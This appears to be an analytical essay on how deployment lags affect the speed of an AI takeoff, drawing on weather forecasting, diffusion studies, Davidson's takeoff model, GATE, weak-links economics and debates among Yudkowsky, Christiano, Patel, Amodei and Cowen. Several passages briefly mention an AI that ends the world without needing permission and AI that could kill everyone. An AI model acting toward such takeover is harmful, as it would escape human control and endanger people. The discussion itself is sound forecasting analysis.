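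The centre could also keep its physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) announced that the AI model would run alongside it, so forecasters still had everything they had before. The AI forecast used roughly a thousandth of the energy of the physics-based one, started from the same observations and went out through the same channels. On the AI model's first full day, ECMWF sent the model's data to 46 sites around the world, according to ECMWF's review of the year.

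ECMWF already had much of what an AI developer needs. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan) notes that most AI weather models were trained on ECMWF's archive. The centre's governing council strongly backed the project, and the technology companies had shown that others would build such models if ECMWF did not.

Weather forecasting is evidence against the simplest version of the view that deployment takes longer when errors do more harm. A bad hurricane forecast can kill many people, yet a public body adopted AI in about two years. Forecasts were easy to check and a backup already existed, which seems to have mattered more than the potential harm.

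But weather forecasting is only loosely comparable to the five cases. GraphCast outperformed a computer program, and ECMWF added another program, so nobody had to replace a professional or change who signs a document. Weather forecasting also has a launch date but no known ten-percent date, because nobody has counted how many decisions rely on the AI forecasts. ECMWF expects AI to become the default for most forecasting but plans to keep its physics models, partly as a backup for events such as a large volcanic eruption.

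Researchers also still disagree about how well AI predicts rare extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts Zhang and colleagues, who found AI worse at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, with Olivetti and Messori, who found it slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Some of the conflict comes from the method of comparison. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared models that give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single forecast. AI clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based system on extreme heat, including record-breaking heat, in every region examined. That result came 20 months after ECMWF launched its AI system, which it could do before the question was settled because the physics-based system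 was still running.

### Are lags getting shorter?

In the first table, later benchmarks have shorter lags mostly because less time has passed since their dates. The benchmark dates run from 2007 to about 2025, and the lags fall from 19 years to one. A lag that began in 2022 can't be longer than four years by 2026, however slowly the technology spreads. Driving and imaging haven't reached ten percent, so their lags are the ages of their benchmarks.

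Economists have much longer records for earlier technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them 45 years after invention on average. This "adoption lag" ends when a technology arrives in a country, whereas a deployment lag ends when the technology does a tenth of the work. Arrival dates are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn infer them from the growth curve, which is steep soon after a technology arrives and flatter later. A technology can also arrive early and stay rare, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates the intensity of use separately.

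*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), an earlier version of the study, found that differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explained only 18%. This supports looking for causes of the lags in the technology itself. The paper also found that adoption sped up throughout the two centuries, starting long before computers.

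Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies. These are some of their average adoption lags:

| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
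| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all the technologies, the lag falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. At that rate, it halves in about 62 years (ln 2 / 0.0111) and would fall by only 18% between 2007 and 2025. Fink and colleagues found a much faster fall of 5.7% a year for inventions after 1990, but even at that rate a 19-year lag would still be about seven years by 2025.

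The faster rate is also a weak basis for forecasting AI. It comes from only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and each could reuse sites and customers from the one before. The data count the people a network covers, who can far outnumber those who use it. They also end in 2023, so no lag for 4G could be longer than 14 years. Solar power and electric cars, which need expensive equipment, took decades. Their lags, like driving's, depend on the starting point chosen. The 1973 electric car, for example, was only a prototype.

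### Users, hours and output

Generative AI has gained users very quickly. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024. The update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, put the figure at 54.6% a year later. By contrast, about 20% of people had adopted personal computers within three years of the first mass-market model. *Lab vs. Life* reports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that computers were expensive and that people may have used them for many more hours. Generative AI could therefore have spread more slowly than the PC by a measure that accounts for intensity of use.

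Figures from the same survey programme, in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, show how much the measure matters:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The same technology has therefore reached about 39%, 6% or 2% of work, depending on the measure. If users work average hours, AI assists them for about 16% of their working time (the second row divided by the first, 6.3 / 39.2), or roughly six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Saved time is the closest of the three measures to extra output, but it relies on people's own estimates, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial. Even if the estimate is right, output rises only if workers use the saved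 time productively.

At the recent rate of growth, AI would assist with 10% of all work hours in about two to three years. That would still not meet the 10% standard used for the five cases, because most of this use is assistive.

Use is also uneven among people who do the same work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their main tasks they regularly used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but no task had a usage rate above 70%. Published scores of how well AI suits each task explained between 7% and 44% of the variation in use across tasks. Clerical workers used it less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or weaker technical skills.

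The six factors can't explain why one of two people with the same task uses AI and the other doesn't. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning is part of the reason, since people who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for their others. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares Europe with the United States, found that adoption was also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. If learning is a large part of the delay, AI use will keep deepening for some years even without better models.

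## How lags would change the speed of a takeoff

If every use of AI came ten years late, the transition to general AI would start ten years later but happen at the same speed. Lags slow a takeoff only if they are longest for the work that AI learns to do last.

Let *T*(*c*) be the year in which AI becomes able to do a share *c* of all work, and let *L*(*c*) be the lag for the work it has just become able to do. AI then actually does that work from the year *T*(*c*) + *L*(*c*). The impact takeoff, measured from 20% of work to all of it, lasts

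[*T*(100%) − *T*(20%)] + [*L*(100%) − *L*(20%)]

years. The size of the lag cancels out, and only its change from start to finish matters.

Suppose AI can do 20% of work in 2030 and all of it in 2033. These dates and the lags in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Lag | AI does 20% of work | AI does all work | Length of impact takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years throughout | 2035 | 2038 | 3 years |
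| Falls from five years to two | 2035 | 2035 | None: a sudden jump |
| Rises from two years to fifteen | 2032 | 2048 | 16 years |

With a constant five-year lag, AI can do all the work two years before it actually does 20% of it. Anyone who judged AI by its effect on the economy would see the transition begin in 2035, after the capability takeoff had ended. If the lag instead shrinks steadily from five years to two, AI goes from doing 20% of the work to doing all of it within a single year.

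The lag could also fall by more than three years. The formula then gives an earlier date for the last of the work than for the first 20%, which can happen when a later system also does the earlier work. For example, a hospital that has gone a decade without buying single-disease image readers might buy a general system within two years. The general system could read those images too, so the hospital would automate that work before the old lag ended.

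The lag could also plausibly grow. AI has spread quickly in coding, but the work it reaches last may need new machines or new laws.

### How unused ability builds up

While a lag lasts, the gap between what AI can do and what it does keeps growing. In the falling-lag example, AI can do all work by the end of 2033 but still does less than 20% of it at the end of 2034, then does all of it by the end of 2035.

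How suddenly such a gap can close depends on what caused it. A rule can change in a day, and German clinics that already run Vara's software could let it report normal mammograms soon after the guidelines allowed it. Robotaxis couldn't spread that quickly after a change in the law, because manufacturers would still have to build millions of them. Delays caused by rules or distrust can therefore end in a sudden jump in impact, while a shortage of equipment makes the impact gradual even after everyone has agreed to deployment.

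### Would growth stay ordinary until the end?

Yudkowsky's position in the 2021 debate is an extreme version of the falling lag. He imagined a company whose AI ends the world. The same technology could have produced a true self-driving car, but regulators would have taken a few years longer to approve the car than the AI took to kill everyone. He thought only improvements big enough to get around the authorities, as Bitcoin did, succeed in the modern economy. He expected flawless machine translation to do little for trade or migration, because most of the barriers aren't about language. In his view, the lag stays long for every AI up to some threshold and then drops to nearly zero, because an AI above the threshold doesn't need anyone's permission.

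Christiano replied that AI could improve plenty without a fight over housing or medicine, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some governments would refuse, but that it was unlikely the whole world would. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world rejects open borders, so regulators are capable of all making the same mistake.

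Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a test when Christiano said that world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. They agreed that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would fit Christiano's forecast much better than Yudkowsky's. It hasn't happened yet, but neither of them expected it by 2026, so its absence is little evidence either way.

Christiano also conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his overall chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

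The evidence since 2021 is mixed. Regulators in several American states let driverless cars onto the road well before general AI existed, which counts against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's claim. Income from coding tools fits his view better. He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick a relatively unregulated industry such as coding. Christiano guessed loosely that income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, annual doubling would give $320 million in 2026. Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of just over $2.5 billion a year by February. But weaker coding assistants had been on sale for years by then, which is the gradual build-up Christiano expected.

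### Davidson's model, step by step

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mostly from examples. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to calculate how fast takeoff would be. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He chose 20% because a few isolated successes, such as driving, could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

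The calculation treats takeoff as a distance to cover at some speed. The unit of distance is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

1. Davidson guessed that AI able to do everything needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. That is four powers of ten, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.
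2. If people invest heavily and AI doesn't help, effective compute grows by about half a power of ten a year. Takeoff then lasts 4 / 0.5 = 8 years.
3. A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthens this to about 12 years.
4. Letting AI do a growing share of research and other work shortens it to about 5 years.
5. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median takeoff was about 3 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

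He expected AI to be far better than people at nearly everything within another year. By then AI could multiply the labour that goes into improving training methods by more than ten, and the efficiency of those methods was already doubling about once a year.

#### What happens if people don't use the AI

The model leaves out deployment lags, apart from the year of adjustment allowed by "readily", but steps 3 and 4 show roughly how much a lag could matter. If nobody used AI for anything until it could do everything, takeoff would last about 12 years instead of 5. In Davidson's main scenario, slow adoption could not lengthen takeoff much more than that, provided that investors keep paying. A lag confined to hospitals and taxis would lengthen it much less, because AI would still be speeding up its own development.

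Davidson made a smaller allowance for lags. He judged that takeoff would generally take about 30% longer because of deployment lags, the time workers need to change jobs, and tasks such as gathering data. He made this adjustment by eye. It hardly changed his median of 3 years but raised his 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20. He also gave more weight to a takeoff of under a year, in case AI's abilities improved in a sudden jump.

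All of those figures are about capability. Davidson noted that lags can make takeoff in impact *faster* if they delay weak AI more than strong AI. He expected the time between AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output and AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than his model implied. The dangerous AI could even come first.

His simulations make it possible to estimate what growth would look like. In the median run, world output doubles every 21.1 years at a point ten years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, and every 0.7 years at a point one year before. If output trails ability by a fixed lag, growth at the moment when AI can do everything is the growth that the model assigns to an earlier date:

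| Lag between ability and output | World growth when AI can do all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 year | About 170% a year |
| 2 years | 33% |
| 5 years | 8.6% |
| 10 years | 3.3% |

Shifting the curve this way is crude, because slower growth would also leave less money for AI and so delay the AI itself. But it suggests that Yudkowsky's prediction of ordinary growth doesn't depend on regulators blocking AI everywhere. An average lag of ten years, shorter than the lag for driving has been, would be enough.

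### What newer models assume about adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also concerns capability, so AI companies' own use of AI matters most in it. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

Epoch AI built its model, GATE, to predict economic growth, so one might expect it to deal with adoption in more detail. It does include frictions, but they are mostly frictions of investment. According to *GATE* (2025), adding an amount *I* of equipment to an existing stock *K* costs

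*I* + *a* × *I*² / (2*K*)

where *a* sets how expensive it is to hurry. If *a* is two years, enlarging the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the equipment itself, and doubling it in a year costs twice as much. Once AI can do a task, however, the model lets it start at once, limited only by the computing power available.

GATE's default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out that figure as unbelievable, and with 2027 a few weeks away, there is no sign of such growth. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that some of the model's predictions are unrealistic, such as the immediate investment of 20% of world output.

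Users can switch on three further frictions, in which investors are unsure how far automation will go, companies don't capture the full benefit of their research, and workers who lose their jobs to AI can't move into other work. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that with all three on, the world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth still explodes around full automation.

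That finding is weaker than it sounds, because none of the three involves a regulator, a liability insurer or a customer who doesn't trust the product. The paper leaves modeling rules that would keep AI out of jobs such as lawyer or judge to a future version. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that without regulatory, legal and social frictions, the model can't be used to answer the most interesting question, which is what to expect if there is no takeoff. GATE's results therefore show roughly how fast growth could be without the delays seen in radiology, but not whether growth would survive them.

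### Weak links

Even when people adopt AI immediately, output may rise slowly because the remaining tasks limit it. The economist Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his example of a desktop computer, which has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because the work also requires things other than computing.

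Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into a formula. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>*σ* / (1 − *σ*)</sup>

where *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so with *σ* at one half, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work comes to about a third of the economy. With their preferred *σ* of 0.3, automating it perfectly would raise output by just under a fifth.

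The result is very sensitive to *σ*. The same automation raises output by half when *σ* is 0.5 and more than triples it when *σ* is 0.75. The formula also holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over contribute nothing elsewhere. Davidson used weak links too, but he let those people move to the remaining tasks and assumed a *σ* of about two thirds. In the simple version of his model, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between two and eight, compared with about 1.35 in Jones and Tonetti's formula.

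#### Slow growth, then an explosion

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth in a model where automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

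Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a later version in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor still considers this too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% by then, mainly on the expectation that automation will come sooner.

In this model too, firms switch from people to machines as soon as the machines are cheaper, so growth is slow because of the last few tasks, not because of regulation or distrust. With *σ* at 0.3, perfect automation of 95% of tasks multiplies output by only 20<sup>0.3/0.7</sup>, or about 3.6, so the explosion requires automating the other 5% as well.

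Weak links could therefore make the release of unused AI ability much more abrupt. A law that reserved 5% of essential tasks for people would limit output as much as if AI couldn't do them. Growth could stay moderate for years while everything else was automated, and repealing the law could then raise output by far more than 5%. This reasoning supports both economists who expect a takeoff to start slowly and forecasters who expect it to end with very rapid growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take these bottlenecks.

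The specific dates deserve little confidence because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". Their central estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

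The slower scenario also assumes that AI will continue a historical trend, though whether it will is part of the dispute. And the model uses a single automation process for both ordinary goods and new ideas, so it doesn't allow AI to automate its own research years before it automates nursing, which is what AI companies are trying to achieve.

AI could also be very dangerous even if growth is modest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great damage. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output, but somebody could use it to hack the financial system.

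### When slow deployment slows AI research

Davidson expected no large lags in AI research or chip production, because neither deals directly with the public and both face fewer regulations. Slow deployment elsewhere can still hold back AI research if it deprives the companies doing it of money, data or hardware.

Deployment affects AI progress most directly through money, but this effect is weak in Davidson's model. Without help from AI, the effective compute of the largest training run eventually grows about 2.5-fold a year. If AI raised world economic growth from 3% to 7%, spending on training would grow four percentage points faster, and effective compute would grow about 2.6-fold a year. AI's direct contribution to research matters far more. In the median run, one year before full automation, the efficiency of training methods doubles every 0.2 years, while world output doubles every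 0.7 years.

So far AI companies have also found money for training runs elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly while autonomous AI did hardly any driving or radiology. But the company was still losing money, and investors who cover losses eventually want profits. If lags in the rest of the economy convinced them that profits were decades away, they could stop paying for larger training runs. Davidson's model can't represent this well, because it assumes that investment starts rising rapidly once AI can do about 6% of tasks.

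Data is harder to assess because both Davidson's model and GATE leave it out. Narayanan's argument that AI must now learn by doing is strongest for jobs like driving. In such fields, a long lag also delays ability, so *T*(*c*) moves later along with the impact. It is much less clear that an AI needs experience in hospitals to get better at designing training runs, since the data for that comes mostly from code and experiments, which AI companies produce themselves.

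Outside frictions seem most likely to affect AI research through hardware. New chips need factories and data centres need electricity, and a company can't supply all of this by changing its own rules. *GATE* names power supply and chip-making capacity as limits that its adjustment costs don't fully capture. Davidson accepted that lags might be long enough for general AI to arrive before earlier systems had done much to improve hardware. He still thought better software alone could probably keep accelerating progress after that, though the need to run expensive experiments might prevent it.

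## Whether general AI would face the same frictions

The argument that general AI will spread slowly has three premises:

1. Narrow AI spread slowly after it matched people on tests.
2. The causes lay mostly outside the AI, in laws, organisations and habits.
3. The same causes would delay general AI.

The first premise fits driving and radiology but not free translation or coding. The second is doubtful even for driving and radiology, where engineers spent most of the delay finishing the technology. But the third could be true even if the second is false. Institutions have rarely had to decide what to do with an AI that was ready for a whole job, so past cases provide little evidence of how long they would take.

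### Missing ability or slow diffusion?

Patel thinks people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that AI lacks the necessary abilities. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he recalls a biologist saying at dinner that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do that. Patel objects that nobody would build a training programme for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. People are valuable because they learn such things on the job from a little explanation and experience.

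He has had the same trouble in his own business. He told Amodei that a language model does a passable job of picking the best clips from an interview transcript, but he still hires people to do it because he can't coach the model as he would a new employee.

Patel's main evidence is revenue. He argues that if AI could do what knowledge workers do, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. In December 2025 he estimated that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what such AI would earn, and concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as people.

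In the interview with Amodei, Patel said that employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about 1/5,000 of that at the end of 2025 and had risen to $81 billion, or about 1/600, by the end of October 2026.

The rise in revenue mostly supports Patel. Laws and purchasing departments changed little in those ten months, while the models improved a lot, so better models are the most likely reason customers spent nine times as much. But revenue would also have grown if people were gradually discovering what the 2025 models could already do, and the revenue figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

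The level of revenue is weaker evidence than its growth, because competition can make AI cheap. Suppose AI did a tenth of all paid work at 1% of the human wage. AI companies would earn

10% × 1% × $50 trillion = $50 billion

a year, which is less than Anthropic's current run rate. Low revenue is therefore compatible with AI doing a great deal of work. The price would stay closer to human wages if general AI were scarce, as it might be at first because of a shortage of chips.

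Patel also predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on learning on the job and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, without having automated all knowledge work. Anthropic's growth slowed during 2026, but even at its pace from April to October, about sevenfold a year, it alone would reach $200 billion in April 2027. Amodei thinks existing methods are probably enough for trillions, even if models never learn on the job as people do. He noted that a new engineer may need six months to get to know a codebase, while a model can read it at the start of each task. Patel replied that code is unusual because most of what a newcomer needs to know is in the codebase. If AI revenue stays concentrated in coding over the next few years, Patel is probably right that models still need to learn on the job.

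Narayanan and Kapoor agree that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, but they treat this as a limit outside the AI. For the three premises, Patel's classification seems better, because general AI can by definition learn on the job. It would still need time to pick up a company's unwritten knowledge, but perhaps no more than a new employee needs.

Even in the classic examples of slow diffusion, technology spread slowly partly because it couldn't yet do the job. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* recounts that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and that engines took about a century to power ships and locomotives. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not wheels. It also burned so much fuel that it mostly made sense at coal mines, and it was far too heavy to move itself. Factory electrification is a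 better precedent for the second premise, because owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and workers around them.

### Could AI join the economy like an immigrant?

Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues against the third premise. Byrnes says that highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and that general AI will be able to do it in whatever way they do. The usual forecast of decades comes from comparing AI with earlier technologies, which people had to learn to use. If the right comparison is with a capable newcomer who looks for work and learns the job, the forecast falls to months or weeks.

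Patel thinks AI would be even easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, but they would know what to expect from another copy of a model that has already done well.

Byrnes (2025) describes an AI that can do what ambitious human adults do, including founding companies and remotely operating unfamiliar robots after very little practice. He stresses that it doesn't exist yet. General AI as defined here only needs to do jobs at a computer, so it would have a harder time with physical work than the AI Byrnes describes.

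One commenter on *Big tech transitions* doubted that the typical immigrant integrates within weeks, writing that immigrants can quickly find odd jobs but hardly any soon run an important desk at an investment bank. This is a fair point about immigrants in general, but Byrnes specified skilled ones.

Foreign doctors are a harder case for Byrnes, because they are highly skilled and still can't start work. A surgeon with twenty years of experience who moves to the United States usually has to pass the American licensing exams and repeat several years of hospital training, although some states have begun to relax this. Moving doesn't change the surgeon's ability, so nearly all of the delay is friction. The same surgeon could take a job at a drug company straight away. General AI would probably also enter work that needs no licence quickly, and other work only after a long delay.

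The comparison with doctors is too pessimistic about AI in one way, because each surgeon must requalify individually, while a regulator could approve every copy of an AI at once. It is too optimistic in another, because surgeons have a route to a licence, but no exam will let an AI sign a radiology report for Medicare until the rules change. Immigrants also need permission to enter the country, and governments often refuse it to people whom employers would gladly hire.

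The deeper disagreement is whether AI will help workers or replace them. Another commenter in the same discussion, who runs the website Gwern.net, had been asking artists about designing decorative initial letters for his pages. The work would have cost thousands of dollars and taken months. When image generators became good enough, he dropped the artists that night. He argued that artists may take decades to learn how to work with AI, but a customer can replace them in minutes. Such a fast switch requires a customer who can judge the result alone and faces no legal barrier, which was true for the decorative letters but is not true for a patient choosing a surgeon.

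### Safety, reorganisation and learning by doing

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for slow diffusion with uses where mistakes are serious. They compiled about 50 applications in which software predicts people's behaviour or outcomes to help make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they may be used, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion in such work to stay slow.

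One of their examples is a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis. The case is a good reason to be cautious about test results, but it's a poor example of friction because the tool didn't work.

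The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

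In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix different uses. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys are hard to reconcile, and both are now old. In any case, they cover doctors who use AI as an aid, so they show that individuals can get around a purchasing department, but not that a doctor would let AI treat patients alone while malpractice law and professional codes are still in force.

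The AI Futures Project's stronger point is that its forecast depends only on adoption by AI companies, governments and the armed forces. If AI companies use AI to build much better AI, hospitals' caution won't stop them. The group accepts that industry would face more barriers, especially where it needs robots and rebuilt factories, but doesn't consider them insurmountable.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety also limits how fast AI can learn by doing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took two decades because developers couldn't put many more cars on the road until the existing ones were safe enough. The AI Futures Project objects that the cars needed so much practice because they learned inefficiently, and that future AI may learn more efficiently. It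 compares the cars with teenagers, who learn to drive in a few months and are sometimes passable after 10 or 20 hours.

The AI Futures Project seems right about driving, since an AI that learned as quickly as a teenager wouldn't need two decades of practice. Its reply works less well for knowledge that nobody has yet. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a more efficient learner could get more out of each trial and might need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait five years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in economic policy, where experiments affect people who may not accept them.

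They think that even an AI that could improve itself would face limits it could not remove by changing its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Amodei's middle view

Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. He told Patel that a large company needs legal and security approval before it can adopt Claude Code. Its leaders must also decide that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, explain the decision to managers two levels below, and plan how to give the tool to 3,000 developers. Some companies are so eager that they shortcut their usual purchasing process. Amodei's company profits from the belief that AI will spread quickly, but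 he has direct experience of what slows his customers down.

Amodei doesn't think general AI would be "an infinitely compelling product" either. He guessed that it might let revenue grow threefold to tenfold a year, even from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars. Starting from $81 billion, revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2.3 years at the slower rate and 1.1 years at the faster. Matching the $50 trillion that people earn in wages would take about 5.8 years at the slower rate and 2.8 at the faster. Even on his optimistic assumptions, friction could delay the full economic effect by several years.

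He estimated that trillions in revenue would follow one to five years after AI amounts to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he doubted it would take five. Medicine would be slower, because a general AI might discover a cure quickly, but somebody would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach people, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine.

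### Cowen's slow institutions

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI but expects a slower transition than Amodei does. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he attributes much of the delay to *cost disease*, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to make up a growing share of the economy.

Suppose half of all workers are in a sector where AI raises output per worker tenfold, and the other half are in a sector that doesn't use AI. If people want to keep buying equal amounts of the two sectors' products, the slow sector now needs ten workers for every one in the fast sector. About 91% of all workers end up in the slow sector, and total output rises by only 82%. Cowen thinks the slow sector consists largely of government and industries it subsidises, and he suggests convincing people in AI of this by having them sit through a university faculty senate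 meeting.

Cowen's version differs from the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model, where firms switch to machines as soon as the machines are cheaper. In his slow sector, organisations don't use AI well even when it could do the work. A more efficient rival would normally take their customers, but it can't easily take over a government department.

He also argues that the people working with AI will slow it down. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the FDA would still take as long to approve each one. In some kinds of teamwork the weakest member sets the pace, and that member will soon be human. A somewhat smarter model then adds little, because its human colleagues can't use the extra intelligence.

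Byrnes's argument directly challenges this last point. If general AI could run a whole company, it wouldn't have to work at the speed of human colleagues. The company would still deal with human regulators, customers and courts, so Cowen's point about the FDA would still hold. How much that matters depends on the industry. A firm that designs software has little to do with regulators, while a drug company can't sell its drugs without their approval.

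Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and says the world will therefore be very different in a few decades. But growth of 2.5% instead of 2% makes people only about 16% richer after 30 years. His forecast had changed little by May 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported his view that growth of 2.5% with AI could keep America's debt manageable. He bases it partly on the observation that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, for reasons he says he can't fully explain. That record is a sensible starting point for predicting the effect of a new tool, but it is weak evidence about an AI that could replace most workers, since no earlier technology could do that.

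### Friction by friction

These positions are easier to compare one friction at a time, because general AI could remove some frictions itself but would leave others in place.

| Friction | What general AI could do | What competition could do | What needs law, construction or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Make fewer mistakes and record its reasons | Reward developers who accept the risk | Rules on who pays for harm |
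| Licensing | Pass exams and prepare applications | Move work to places that allow AI | Laws that require a human professional |
| Integration | Connect itself to old software | Replace slow firms with new ones | Limits on access to private data |
| Distrust | Work alongside staff to build a record | Penalise firms that wait too long | Evidence about outcomes that appear slowly |
| Long tail | Handle rare cases as well as people do | Pay for larger trials | Proof that very rare failures really are rare |
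| Physical capital | Design factories and plan construction | Pay more for speed | Chips, power lines, robots and vehicles |

General AI could reduce *liability* by making fewer mistakes, but insurers also care about whether the mistakes happen together. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $200 million. If all the clinics use the same AI and a single fault would affect them all, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. A more general model would make this worse, because the same fault could also affect law firms and banks.

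A rich developer could accept that risk itself, as Waymo does for its cars, and would win customers from developers who refused. Governments could also cap the damages or act as insurer of last resort. Without one of these measures, some insurers would be right to refuse to cover even a system that is safer on average than the people it replaces.

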